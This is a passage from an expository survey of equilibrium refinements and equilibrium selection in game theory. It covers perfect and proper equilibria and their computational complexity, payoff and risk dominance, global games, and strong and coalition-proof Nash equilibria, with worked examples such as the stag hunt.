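In *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017) give every action a small fixed minimum probability and add a penalty term that makes each player's best response change gradually as the opponent's strategy changes. In their experiments, the method found much stronger strategies at rarely reached decisions and converged about as fast as good solvers for plain Nash equilibrium. It does not guarantee a perfect equilibrium, because the minimum stays fixed. Farina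 and colleagues describe such results as "approximate solutions to approximate solution concepts". *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) presents a method that adjusts the minimum probabilities as it runs.

Refinement can also help against an opponent who makes no mistakes. Strong poker programs compute a rough strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint, and then solve the current part of the game again in more detail during play. To stay safe, they solve an auxiliary game in which the opponent can either enter this part or take the payoff the blueprint would have allowed. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) show in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* that equilibria with the same value in the auxiliary game can perform very differently in the full game.

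Their example is matching pennies in which the guesser gets 1 for a correct guess, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for forfeiting. The value of the game is 1/2. Suppose the blueprint forfeits half the time and otherwise guesses heads. Against an opponent who chooses tails, it gets −1/2 on average. The blueprint is still an equilibrium strategy in the auxiliary game, because the opponent can take the payoff on offer and never enter. If the opponent enters with even a tiny probability, forfeiting is no longer optimal. Every strategy that never forfeits guarantees at least 0.

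Kubíček and colleagues therefore require such small mistakes only at the point of entry. They tested this on two card games and a dice game, using blueprints of varying quality. They measured exploitability, which is how much more than the value of the game an opponent can get by playing a best response. The refinement did not increase exploitability, and in some cases it reduced it by more than half.

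### How hard the problem is

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with their size. The results below use six classes:

- **P** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.
- **PPAD** contains the problems that reduce to finding a point that a continuous function made of linear pieces maps to itself.
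- **FIXPₐ** contains the problems that reduce to approximating such a point when the function may also multiply variables.
- **PLS** contains the problems that reduce to finding a solution that no single small change improves.
- **CLS** contains the problems that belong to both PPAD and PLS.
- **NP-hard** problems are at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

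A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, and approximating one with three or more players is FIXPₐ-complete. Hansen and Nie (2026), in *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria*, review results showing that perfect and proper equilibria of games given as payoff tables are as hard to find as Nash equilibria.

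In the table below, "table version" and "tree version" show whether a refinement applies to complete plans or to separate decisions.

| Game | Perfect equilibrium | Proper equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff table, two players, zero-sum | P | P |
| Payoff table, two players | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Payoff table, three or more players | FIXPₐ-complete | FIXPₐ-complete |
| Tree, two players, zero-sum | P (both versions and quasi-perfect) | P (both versions) |
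| Tree, two players | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete (table version) |
| Tree, three or more players | FIXPₐ-complete | FIXPₐ-complete (table version) |
| Potential game, pure equilibria | PLS-complete | PLS-complete (payoff tables) |
| Potential game made of two-player games, mixed equilibria | In CLS | In CLS |
| Polytope game | As for trees | NP-hard (table version) |

**Potential games.** In a potential game, a single function, the potential, changes by as much as the payoff of any player who deviates alone. Game 1 has a potential of 1 at (Up, Left) and 0 everywhere else. A search that switches one player's strategy whenever this raises the potential gets stuck at (Down, Right), because switching either player alone leaves the potential at 0. If both players make mistakes with probability *ε*, the average potential there is *ε*², and switching Row to Up raises it to *ε*(1 − *ε*). The search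 then moves to (Up, Left), the perfect equilibrium.

Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, prove that finding a pure perfect equilibrium of a potential game is still in PLS. Their PLS results are for games whose payoffs come from a compact formula, since with a full payoff table one could check every cell. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a pure perfect equilibrium in some routing games where all players have the same start and destination. In some potential games, players who take turns best responding reach a Nash equilibrium quickly but need exponentially many steps to reach a perfect one, and in others the reverse is true.

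**Proper equilibria in trees.** *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, February 2026) shows that finding a proper equilibrium of a tree is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, which settles a question that had been open for almost two decades. The paper uses the table version of properness, which compares complete plans, and a player with 30 yes-or-no decisions has about a billion of them. The proof shows that ranking the 30 decisions is enough. Suppose each "yes" lowers the player's payoff. The player says "yes" with a tiny probability *δ* at the decision where that lowers the payoff least, with probability *δ*² at the next, and so on. Some distribution over all the plans produces exactly these probabilities and satisfies Myerson's condition.

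This does not extend to polytope games, in which linear inequalities describe each player's set of strategies. Zhang and colleagues construct two-player polytope games in which player 2's choice in a proper equilibrium shows whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum, which is an NP-hard problem. If widely held beliefs about complexity classes are correct, polytope games are the first natural class of games in which finding a refined equilibrium is harder than finding a Nash equilibrium.

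**The tree version of properness.** *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, November 2026) applies Myerson's condition separately at each information set, holding the rest of the player's strategy fixed, including any later mistakes. In Blume and Meier's one-player game, moving on and then choosing the 1 is proper in the table version, but in the tree version the player must take the 1 at once. Ganzfried proves that an algorithm can find an exact equilibrium of this kind in polynomial time, and credits ChatGPT with a substantial part in developing the theorem and proof. The result covers only two-player zero-sum trees in which players remember their own past moves and information, and Ganzfried has not yet turned the algorithm into efficient software.

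### Does hardness count against a prediction?

If players always reached a perfect equilibrium quickly, through some process that a computer could simulate, then the simulation would be a fast algorithm for finding perfect equilibria. If no such algorithm exists, then no such process exists, and we should not expect players to reach these equilibria quickly in every game.

In most kinds of game, the refinements are no harder to find than a Nash equilibrium, so this objection applies equally to both. It also concerns worst cases. In Game 1, a player only has to notice a weakly dominated strategy, and in two-player zero-sum game trees the algorithms are fast. In those trees, the refinements mainly serve as advice on how to play, so whether a computer can find them matters more than whether people would.

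Checking whether a given equilibrium is perfect is a separate problem from finding one. In a two-player payoff table, one can check quickly by looking for weakly dominated strategies. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that with three players the test is NP-hard, even if all three always get the same payoff. Players who had settled on an equilibrium might then be unable to tell whether it was perfect. They could still keep playing it, since each only has to see that deviating alone brings no gain.

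The argument that computational hardness counts against a refinement is clearest for properness in polytope games. In the games that Zhang and colleagues construct, player 2's choice depends on which of player 1's mistakes is more likely, and finding that out means solving the number puzzle. As the mistakes become rarer, player 2's loss from choosing wrongly shrinks to zero, so a real player seems to have little reason to solve a difficult puzzle to avoid it.

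## Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Both pure equilibria of the stag hunt are strict, so the refinements rule out neither. Predicting which one the hunters will reach requires a different kind of criterion. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more. (Stag, Stag) payoff-dominates (Hare, Hare) because it gives each hunter 4 instead of 2. Risk dominance instead compares how much doubt about the opponent each equilibrium can withstand, and it favours (Hare, Hare).

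In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), Harsanyi and Selten used both criteria and let payoff dominance decide when they conflict, though Harsanyi later changed his mind.

### The case for payoff dominance

Suppose two software companies each choose one of two technical standards, H and L. Each gets 2 if both choose H, 1 if both choose L, and 0 if they choose differently. Almost everyone thinks both should choose H. But as *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* (2014) explains, this does not follow from the companies being rational and knowing the payoffs, just as the hunters could not deduce which equilibrium to play.

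Harsanyi and Selten filled this gap with an axiom that rational players play a payoff-dominant equilibrium if there is one. The argument for the axiom is that rational players should be able to rely on each other's collective rationality. Suppose the hunters share a theory of rational play, and each knows that the other accepts it. If the theory recommends (Stag, Stag), both will follow it and get 4. If it recommends (Hare, Hare), both will follow it and get 2. Both theories are self-enforcing, but it seems odd to call the second a theory of rationality when everyone who accepts it would be better off accepting the first.

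The philosopher David Gauthier had proposed a similar principle in 1975. He argued that if exactly one outcome is both Pareto-efficient and the best equilibrium, it is rational for each person to do their part in it.

This argument shows which theory the hunters would like to share, but it doesn't establish that they share it. A hunter who suspects that the other has a different theory should still choose Hare. Colman (2003), in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, concludes that payoff dominance is intuitively compelling but "lacks rational justification".

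Two later theories try to justify payoff dominance. In team reasoning, players ask what they should do as a group and then do their part. The hunters' payoffs add up to 8 if both hunt stag, 4 if both hunt hare, and 3 if they hunt different animals, so the team chooses stag. The difficulty is that team reasoning replaces each player's own payoff with the group's total.

Strong Stackelberg reasoning keeps the individual payoffs. Each player acts as though the other will foresee their choice and play a best response to it. A hunter would get 4 from Stag and 2 from Hare, and so chooses Stag. But the hunters choose at the same time, so neither choice can influence the other. The theory's supporters present the assumption as a mental shortcut that people may use, so the theory is more convincing as psychology than as advice to a hunter who doubts that the other will choose Stag.

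### Aumann's argument about promises

Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that talking would not solve the hunters' problem, even if Row promised to hunt stag.

- If Row really intends to hunt stag, Row gets 4 if Column hunts stag and 0 otherwise.
- If Row secretly intends to hunt hare, Row gets 3 if Column hunts stag and 2 otherwise.

Whether Row plans to hunt stag or hare, Row wants Column to hunt stag and so has a reason to promise to hunt stag. Column therefore learns nothing from the promise about what Row will do. If Column was unwilling to risk hunting stag before the promise, Column should still be unwilling after it.

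The argument depends on a hare hunter doing slightly better when the other hunts stag. If a hare were worth 2 whatever the other did, a hare hunter would have no reason to mislead the other. If it were worth only 1 when the other hunted stag, a hare hunter would want the other to hunt hare too, so only a hunter who intended to hunt stag would promise to do so.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, distinguish two properties of a promise. A promise is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed has an incentive to keep it, and self-signaling if the speaker wants it to be believed only when it is true. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because if Row expects Column to believe it, Row expects 4 from Stag and 3 from Hare. It is not self-signaling, because Row would make the same promise even when planning to hunt hare.

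Farrell and Rabin accept the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would still help considerably to bring the hunters to (Stag, Stag). People start from the literal meaning of words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie. Here, a speaker gains by breaking the promise to hunt stag only if he doubts that it will work. Row will keep the promise if he is confident that Column will believe it, and will hunt hare if he expects Column to ignore it. Column is therefore right to believe the promise in the first case and to ignore it in the second. Both patterns are consistent and the payoffs do not determine which one occurs, so the players also face a coordination problem over whether the promise is believed.

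Timing may also matter. Farrell argued that Aumann's point is compelling if the speaker decides what to do before making the promise, but much less clear if the decision comes afterwards. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, found such a difference in the laboratory. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found agreements fragile in games of Aumann's type.

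Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, describes the disagreement as being about which promises to believe. Farrell thought a promise only had to be self-committing, while Aumann thought it also had to be self-signaling. On either view, the hunters need some expectation about how others treat promises, and Aumann showed that they cannot get it from the payoffs.

### Measuring the risk

Risk dominance starts from what each player would lose by deviating alone, which in the stag hunt is 1 at (Stag, Stag) and 2 at (Hare, Hare). These two losses determine how confident a hunter must be in the other. Choosing Stag over Hare gains 1 if the other hunts stag and loses 2 otherwise, which is why a hunter is indifferent when the other hunts stag with probability 2/3. In general, this probability is

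*p* = (loss at Hare) / (loss at Stag + loss at Hare).

A hunter should therefore hunt stag only if at least two-thirds sure that the other will, but hunt hare if at least one-third sure that the other will hunt hare. (Hare, Hare) risk-dominates (Stag, Stag) because hunting hare remains a best response under greater doubt about whether the other hunter will do the same.

| | (Stag, Stag) | (Hare, Hare) |
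|---|---|---|
| Each hunter's loss from deviating alone | 1 | 2 |
| Product of the two losses | 1 | 4 |
| Confidence in the other that each hunter needs | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Share of belief pairs for which it is best for both | 1/9 | 4/9 |

Harsanyi and Selten defined risk dominance by the product of the players' losses. This gives the same answer as comparing the losses directly when both players are in the same position, and combines their risks when they are not. Equivalently, one equilibrium risk-dominates another if the total confidence the two players need to play it is lower. The last row of the table gives another equivalent test, which compares areas in a square where each point is a pair of beliefs. The region where Hare is best for both hunters is four times as large as the region where Stag is.

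Risk dominance can also settle cases where payoff dominance has nothing to compare. In Nash's unsolvable game, the players disagree about which equilibrium is better:

| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| b | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

The players would lose 5 and 6 by deviating alone from (a, α), and 3 and 2 by deviating alone from (b, β). The products of these losses are 30 and 6, so (a, α) risk-dominates (b, β). Nash reported that people tended to play (a, α).

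### Four axioms

Harsanyi and Selten justified multiplying the losses by showing that it is the only rule for two-by-two games with two strict equilibria that satisfies four axioms.

- **Completeness.** For any two equilibria, either one dominates the other or neither does, and they cannot dominate each other.
- **Symmetry.** If the game is the same for both players, and each prefers a different equilibrium, neither dominates.
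- **Best-reply invariance.** If two games have the same best responses to every belief, the same equilibrium dominates in both.
- **Payoff monotonicity.** If neither equilibrium dominates, or one already does, raising a player's payoff at that one makes it dominate.

The proof starts from best-reply invariance, which implies that dominance can depend only on how confident each player must be that the other will play their part in an equilibrium before playing their own. Suppose that player 1 needs confidence *p* and player 2 needs 1 − *p* for some equilibrium, a total of 1. One game with these requirements pays the players 1 − *p* and *p* at that equilibrium, *p* and 1 − *p* at the other, and 0 if they fail to coordinate. Swapping both the players and the equilibria leaves this game unchanged, so by symmetry neither equilibrium dominates. Any game with a total below 1 can be reached from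 one with a total of 1 by raising a payoff at the first equilibrium, so that equilibrium dominates by monotonicity.

Payoff dominance violates best-reply invariance. Take the stag hunt and subtract 3 from each hunter's payoff whenever the other hunts stag:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Hare | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A hunter cannot affect this deduction, because it depends only on what the other does. The losses from deviating are still 1 and 2, so a hunter still needs to be two-thirds sure that the other will hunt stag before doing the same. But (Hare, Hare) is now the payoff-dominant equilibrium, even though the change gives neither hunter a reason to act differently, whatever they believe about the other.

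This is a fault if payoffs matter only because they determine each player's best response, since the deduction should then change nothing. A defender of payoff dominance can reply that payoffs also affect what players expect of each other. In the original game, both hunters know that they both prefer (Stag, Stag), which might give them a reason to trust each other that the altered game lacks. Aumann's argument bears on this reply, because the altered game also removes the hare hunter's reason to make a false promise.

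### Confidence thresholds in larger games

The confidence that players need in an equilibrium is also a useful measure in larger games. An equilibrium is *p*-dominant if each player's part in it is a best response whenever that player assigns probability at least *p* to all the others playing their parts. The condition is stricter for lower values of *p*. Every Nash equilibrium is 1-dominant, and an equilibrium in dominant strategies is 0-dominant. In the stag hunt, (Stag, Stag) is 2/3-dominant and (Hare, Hare) is 1/3-dominant. In a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is *p*-dominant for some *p* below 1/2, and the other equilibrium is not. With more strategies, there may be no equilibrium that is *p*-dominant for such a *p*.

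Shin, Rob and Morris (1995), in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, introduced p-dominance to explain why small gaps in what players know about each other can leave only one equilibrium. Their "belief potential" measures how far doubts can spread through players' beliefs about one another's beliefs. If an equilibrium's *p* is below the belief potential, it is the only equilibrium left. The result covers games with many actions.

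In Game 1, a player who deviates from (Up, Left) loses 1 and a player who deviates from (Down, Right) loses nothing, so the products of the two players' losses are 1 and 0. Up is a best response to any belief, so (Up, Left) is 0-dominant, while Down is a best response only if Row is certain that Column will play Right. The loss comparison thus favours the equilibrium that perfection selects, although the other has twice the payoff. However, Harsanyi and Selten's definition does not cover Game 1, because (Down, Right) is not a strict equilibrium.

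If both payoffs at (Down, Right) are raised to 2.01, the definition applies, and the products of the deviation losses are 1 and 0.0001. (Down, Right) is perfect at 2.01 but not at 2, whereas the risk-dominance comparison barely changes, which seems closer to how a cautious player would think about the two versions.

### Harsanyi and Selten's theory

Harsanyi and Selten wanted a theory that recommends one set of strategies in every game, that players who know it have no reason to depart from, and that depends only on the game's mathematical structure. Van Damme describes the procedure, which has five main steps:

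1. Treat each information set as a separate agent, and give every action the same small probability of occurring by mistake. Solve this perturbed game using the steps below, then let the mistakes vanish.
2. Split the game into parts in which the players' incentives do not depend on anyone outside, and solve those parts first.
3. Delete inferior actions, meaning those for which some other action is a best response to all the same beliefs and to more besides. Merge duplicate actions.
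4. Find the smallest groups of strategies that contain every best response to beliefs about play within the group. Each group supplies one candidate equilibrium. A strict equilibrium forms a group by itself.
5. Compare the candidates in pairs and keep those that the fewest others dominate. Payoff dominance takes precedence over risk dominance. If several candidates remain tied, replace them with the equilibrium that the tracing procedure reaches from their average.

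In the stag hunt, the candidates are the two strict equilibria, and payoff dominance selects (Stag, Stag). In Game 1, step 1 leaves only (Up, Left), because the perturbed game's only equilibrium is near it. If the two payoffs of 2 are raised to 2.01, however, both equilibria are candidates and the theory selects (Down, Right). Each player's predicted payoff therefore rises from 1 to 2.01.

**The tracing procedure** turns vague expectations into an equilibrium. It is used for risk dominance in larger games and for ties in step 5. It starts with a prior, which gives the probability that each player will choose each strategy. It then defines a game for each number *t* from 0 to 1. In each game, a player's payoff is a weighted average, with weight 1 − *t* on the payoff against the prior and weight *t* on the payoff against the opponent's actual strategy. Players therefore respond only to the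 prior at *t* = 0 and play the original game at *t* = 1. The procedure follows the equilibrium as *t* rises from 0 to 1.

Suppose the prior in the stag hunt is that Row will hunt stag with probability 1/2 and Column with probability 4/5. At *t* = 0, Row expects 3.2 from Stag and 2.8 from Hare and plans to hunt stag. Column expects 2 from Stag and 2.5 from Hare and plans to hunt hare. These plans do not fit together, and as *t* rises each hunter gives more weight to what the other is actually planning:

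- Row, facing a hare hunter, gets 3.2(1 − *t*) from Stag and 2.8(1 − *t*) + 2*t* from Hare. These are equal at *t* = 1/6.
- Column, facing a stag hunter, gets 2 + 2*t* from Stag and 2.5 + 0.5*t* from Hare. These are equal at *t* = 1/3.

Row switches first, from stag to hare at *t* = 1/6. Both then plan to hunt hare, neither has a reason to change again, and the path ends at (Hare, Hare). If the prior probabilities were 3/5 and 9/10 instead, Column would switch first, from hare to stag at *t* = 1/6, and the path would end at (Stag, Stag).

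For some priors both hunters would switch at the same moment, and the path splits. A second version of the procedure penalizes using any strategy too rarely, which makes the path smooth and leads it to the mixed equilibrium.

To compare two equilibria for risk dominance, Harsanyi and Selten derive the prior from the players' uncertainty about which equilibrium is the solution. Row attaches some probability *z* to (Stag, Stag) and hunts stag if *z* is above 2/3. Column does not know *z* and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so Column expects Row to hunt stag with probability 1/3. Row expects the same of Column. Hare is each player's best response to this prior, so the path starts at (Hare, Hare) and stays there. The product of losses selects the same equilibrium.

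In larger games, risk dominance can be circular, with one equilibrium dominating a second, the second a third, and the third the first. Duplicating a strategy can change the solution, because each copy gets its own share of the mistakes in step 1. The solution can also jump when a payoff changes slightly. Werner Güth and Selten applied the theory to bargaining over an artwork that might be a forgery, and admitted they had no plausible interpretation for some of the jumps in the price.

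Other applications look more sensible. If two players bargain over a dollar and player 1 has an outside option worth *α* dollars, the theory gives player 1 either half the dollar or √*α* dollars, whichever is larger. An outside option worth less than 25 cents therefore makes no difference.

A 1996 result by Henk Norde and colleagues casts doubt on the whole project of selecting among equilibria. A theory is consistent if, when some players are committed to their parts of its solution, its solution for the remaining players is unchanged. Norde and colleagues show that any equilibrium of any game can be embedded in a larger game that has no other equilibrium. So the stag hunt can be embedded in one larger game whose only equilibrium has the hunters hunt stag, and in another whose only equilibrium has them hunt hare. Once the additional players have committed to their parts, the hunters face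 the ordinary stag hunt in both cases, and a consistent theory would have to give it two different solutions. Among solution concepts that always give a solution and under which a lone player maximizes their payoff, only Nash equilibrium is consistent. Harsanyi and Selten, like anyone else who refines Nash equilibrium, would therefore have to give up consistency.

### Why Harsanyi reversed the ranking

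Harsanyi and Selten knew Aumann's argument before he published it, and discussed it in the postscript to their book. They concluded that free communication might not be enough for players to reach a payoff-dominant equilibrium, and that anyone who thinks payoff dominance essential to rationality must build it into the concept of rationality from the start, as they had done. Van Damme finds their reasons for ranking payoff dominance first unconvincing. Harsanyi and Selten seem to concede the main point in the postscript, since they give no way to derive payoff dominance from the interests of individual players.

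By 1995, further reflection on Aumann's arguments had convinced Harsanyi to "use only risk dominance as choice criterion among different equilibria". Harsanyi (1995), in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, measures the strength of each player's incentive to play each strategy, uses these measures to estimate the probability that each equilibrium will emerge, and selects the most probable one. Because this method compares all the equilibria at once, it avoids the cycles that pairwise comparisons can produce.

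Without payoff dominance, a theory can select an equilibrium that is worse for both players. In the companies' choice between H and L, risk dominance also favors H, because a company loses 2 by deviating from H and only 1 by deviating from L. But it favors H for being safer, not for being better for both companies. If H were a little riskier and still twice as good, Harsanyi's later theory could select L.

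### Global games

Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, reached risk dominance by a route that does not assume it. They supposed that players observe the payoffs with a small error. Let a hare be worth *x* if both hunt hare and *x* + 1 if the other hunts stag:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, *x* + 1 |
| Hare | *x* + 1, 0 | *x*, *x* |

At *x* = 2 this is the stag hunt. If *x* is below 0, Stag is the better choice whatever the other player does, and if *x* is above 3, Hare is. When *x* is between 0 and 3, both (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are strict equilibria.

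Suppose *x* is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 4, and each hunter sees *x* with an independent error that is equally likely to be anything from −0.1 to 0.1. If a hunter's estimate of *x* is *y* and the other hunts stag with probability *a*, Stag is worth 4*a* and Hare is worth *y* + *a*, so Stag is better if 3*a* is greater than *y*.

1. A hunter who sees a value below 0 hunts stag, whatever the other may do.
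2. Consider a hunter who sees 0.05. The other has probably seen something similar, and the chance that it was below 0 is about 28 percent. The other will then hunt stag, so Stag is worth at least 1.1 and, if the other hunts stag only in that case, Hare is worth about 0.3. This hunter should also hunt stag. The same reasoning applies to every value up to about 0.14.
3. Both hunters can work this out, so each knows that the other will hunt stag after seeing any value below 0.14. That makes Stag the better choice up to about 0.26.
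4. The argument repeats. A hunter who sees exactly the value reached so far thinks that the other is as likely to have seen less as more, so *a* is at least 1/2. Stag is better as long as 3/2 is greater than *y*, so the process continues until it reaches 3/2.

Hunters who see a value above 3 hunt hare, and the same reasoning extends this choice to lower values, down to 3/2. The only remaining pattern of play is for each hunter to hunt stag after seeing less than 3/2 and hare after seeing more.

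This is what risk dominance predicts. The loss from deviating is 3 − *x* at (Stag, Stag) and *x* at (Hare, Hare), so it is larger at (Hare, Hare) when *x* is above 3/2. In the stag hunt, where *x* = 2, both hunters may hunt hare and get 2 each even when they are practically certain that hunting stag together would give them 4 each. Reducing the errors does not change this and only adds steps to the argument.

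At the threshold, a hunter assigns equal probability to the other's two actions, which is why lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe risk dominance as roughly a best response to a uniform belief. Van Damme and Carlsson proved the result for two-by-two games in general, and it does not depend on the particular distributions used here. Models of learning with rare random errors often select the risk-dominant equilibrium too, for different reasons.

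### What the result requires

The argument needs values of *x* at which Stag or Hare is best regardless of what the other player does. If *x* could only lie between 1/2 and 5/2, the argument could not start, and always hunting stag and always hunting hare would both remain equilibria. Values outside that range can be very unlikely, but the players have to regard them as possible.

The global-game argument requires both hunters to be unsure about the same thing, and each to know that the other observes it with error. Harsanyi showed in 1973 that small private differences in payoffs, independent across players, can justify mixed equilibria and leave all the equilibria of a typical game in place. In a global game, each observation also gives a hunter information about what the other has seen, which lets the reasoning spread from one possible observation to the next. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine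 used small doubts about payoffs to justify equilibria that refinements rejected, whereas the doubts in a global game take a different form and eliminate an equilibrium that every refinement accepts. Kajii and Morris (1997) put both lines of work, and refinements such as perfection, into a single framework of small uncertainty added to a game.

The hunters must trust each other to carry out every step of a long chain of reasoning. With an error of 0.1, it takes two steps to get from 0 to about 0.26. If a hunter doubts that the other will go further, seeing 1 is not enough to make Stag the obvious choice.

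Risk dominance and global games select the same equilibrium in games with two players and two actions, but they can select different ones in larger games. Suppose that *n* hunters each get 1 if all of them hunt stag, that a stag hunter gets 0 otherwise, and that a hare is always worth *x*. Under the tracing procedure's prior, each hunter expects each of the others to hunt stag with probability 1 − *x*, so "all Stag" risk-dominates if (1 − *x*)ⁿ⁻¹ is greater than *x*. In the global game, hunters observe *x* with small errors, and a hunter at the threshold between stag and hare thinks that every number of other stag hunters, from none to all, is equally likely. Stag is then better only if 1/*n* is greater than *x*. With three hunters and *x* = 0.35, risk dominance selects "all Stag", because 0.65² is about 0.42, which is greater than 0.35, but the global game selects "all Hare", because 1/3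 is less than 0.35.

David Frankel, Stephen Morris and Ady Pauzner extended the result in 2003 to games with many players and actions, provided that each player finds higher actions more attractive when others choose higher actions. Oyama (2024), in *Global Games*, sets out their assumptions, including that all payoffs depend on a single unknown number and that the errors are bounded and independent of it. The prediction is still unique as the errors vanish, but in some of these games the equilibrium selected depends on how the errors are distributed.

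**Little public information.** Suppose that both hunters read a forecast that *x* is 2 before making their own observations. The forecast has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. If each hunter's own observation is equally imprecise, their best estimates of *x* combine the two in equal parts. Each hunter hunts stag if this estimate is below some threshold *m*. A hunter exactly at the threshold has to be indifferent, so

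3 × (probability that the other's estimate is below *m*) = *m*.

Three values of *m* now satisfy this condition. At one, close to 3, the hunters almost always hunt stag. At another, close to 0, they almost always hunt hare. The third is about 2.14. The forecast gives each hunter a good idea of what the other believes, so a hunter at an extreme threshold no longer thinks the other is equally likely to be on either side of it. Their situation is nearly the same as when they both knew that *x* was 2.

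If the private observations have a standard deviation of 0.02 instead, there is only one threshold, at about 1.14, and it moves towards 3/2 as the private errors shrink further. The number of thresholds depends on how precise private information is compared with public information. For these payoffs, when both errors are small, a single threshold is guaranteed only if the private standard deviation is below about 1.2 times the square of the public one. With a public forecast error of 0.2, the private error must be below about 0.05. An announcement, a market price or any other signal that everyone sees can therefore bring back the multiple equilibria that the private errors removed.

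## Pareto efficiency within coalitions

Payoff dominance rules out an equilibrium if all the players would prefer a different one. The same test applies to smaller groups. If some players can talk before the game, they may find that they would all gain by changing their strategies together, even though none would gain by changing alone.

### Strong Nash equilibrium

Aumann (1960), in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, restates the strictest test of this kind, which dates from 1959. A set of strategies is a strong Nash equilibrium if no group of players can all raise their payoffs by changing strategies together while everyone else plays as before. A group can be a single player, so every strong Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. A group can also include every player, so no other outcome gives everyone more than a strong Nash equilibrium does.

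In the stag hunt, (Hare, Hare) fails the test because both hunters can switch to Stag and get 4 each instead of 2. The mixed equilibrium fails for the same reason. (Stag, Stag) passes, since no outcome gives either hunter more than 4. In Game 1, Row and Column can move together from (Up, Left) to (Down, Right) and get 2 each instead of 1. Neither can get more than 2, so (Down, Right) is the only strong Nash equilibrium. It is not a perfect equilibrium, because Column might play Left by mistake, but two players who are sure of moving together can ignore that risk.

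Many games have no strong Nash equilibrium. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| Defect | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each player does better by choosing Defect, whatever the other does, so (Defect, Defect) is the only Nash equilibrium. But both players would gain by switching to Cooperate together, so this equilibrium is not strong.

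Aumann was mainly interested in games that the same players repeat forever, with payoffs averaged over all rounds. An outcome of the single game is acceptable if, for every group, the remaining players can prevent its members from all getting more. Aumann proved that the payoffs of acceptable outcomes are exactly those of strong Nash equilibria of the repeated game. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is acceptable, because the other player can hold a lone defector to 2, and the two players cannot both average more than 6. Cooperation is therefore a strong Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if each player threatens to defect forever after any defection. Some games have no acceptable outcome, so repeating them gives no strong Nash equilibrium.

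### Coalition-proof equilibrium

In a single prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to cooperate is worth little, because either player could break it and get 10. Strong Nash equilibrium nevertheless counts this agreement as a reason to reject (Defect, Defect). Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, considered players who can discuss their strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments. Any agreement, including an agreement to deviate, must then be one that its members would keep. Their definition builds up from small groups to larger ones:

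1. With one player, a strategy is coalition-proof if it gives that player the highest possible payoff.
2. With more players, an agreement is self-enforcing if the strategies of every smaller group are coalition-proof in the game that the group plays while everyone else's strategies stay fixed.
3. A self-enforcing agreement is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing agreement gives every player more.

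In a two-player game, the only smaller groups are single players, so the self-enforcing agreements are the Nash equilibria. The coalition-proof equilibria are those that no other Nash equilibrium payoff-dominates. They are (Defect, Defect) in the prisoner's dilemma, (Stag, Stag) in the stag hunt, and (Down, Right) in Game 1. The definition assumes that the hunters will reach (Stag, Stag) if they can talk, which Aumann later disputed in his argument about promises.

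With three players, the restriction to self-enforcing deviations matters more. Xue (1999), in *Negotiation-Proof Nash Equilibrium*, discusses a game by Michael Chwe in which player 1 chooses a row, player 2 a column, and player 3 either A or B. If player 3 chooses A, everyone gets 1 at (U, L) and 0 elsewhere. If player 3 chooses B, the payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 are as follows:

| Player 3 chooses B | L | C | R |
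|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0, 5, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 0 |
| M | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| D | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0 |

(M, C, B) is not a strong Nash equilibrium, because players 1 and 2 could move to (U, R) and get 4 each. But player 2 would then switch to L and get 5, leaving player 1 with nothing. Players 1 and 2 could also move to (D, R) and get 3 each, but player 1 would then switch to U. Neither agreement is self-enforcing, and no other agreement between them gives both more than 2. (M, C, B) is therefore coalition-proof, and no other equilibrium in the game is.

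*Deriving strong and coalition-proof nash equilibria from an abstract system* (Greenberg, 1989) derives both concepts from the same list of possible objections to agreements. An agreement is a strong Nash equilibrium if no group has an objection to it, and coalition-proof if every objection to it faces a valid objection in turn.

### When no agreement is coalition-proof

Some games have no solution even under this weaker concept. In another of Xue's examples, all three players get 0 unless players 1 and 2 play U and L, or D and R.

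| | Player 3 chooses A | Player 3 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| U and L | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 0 |
| D and R | 3, 3, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

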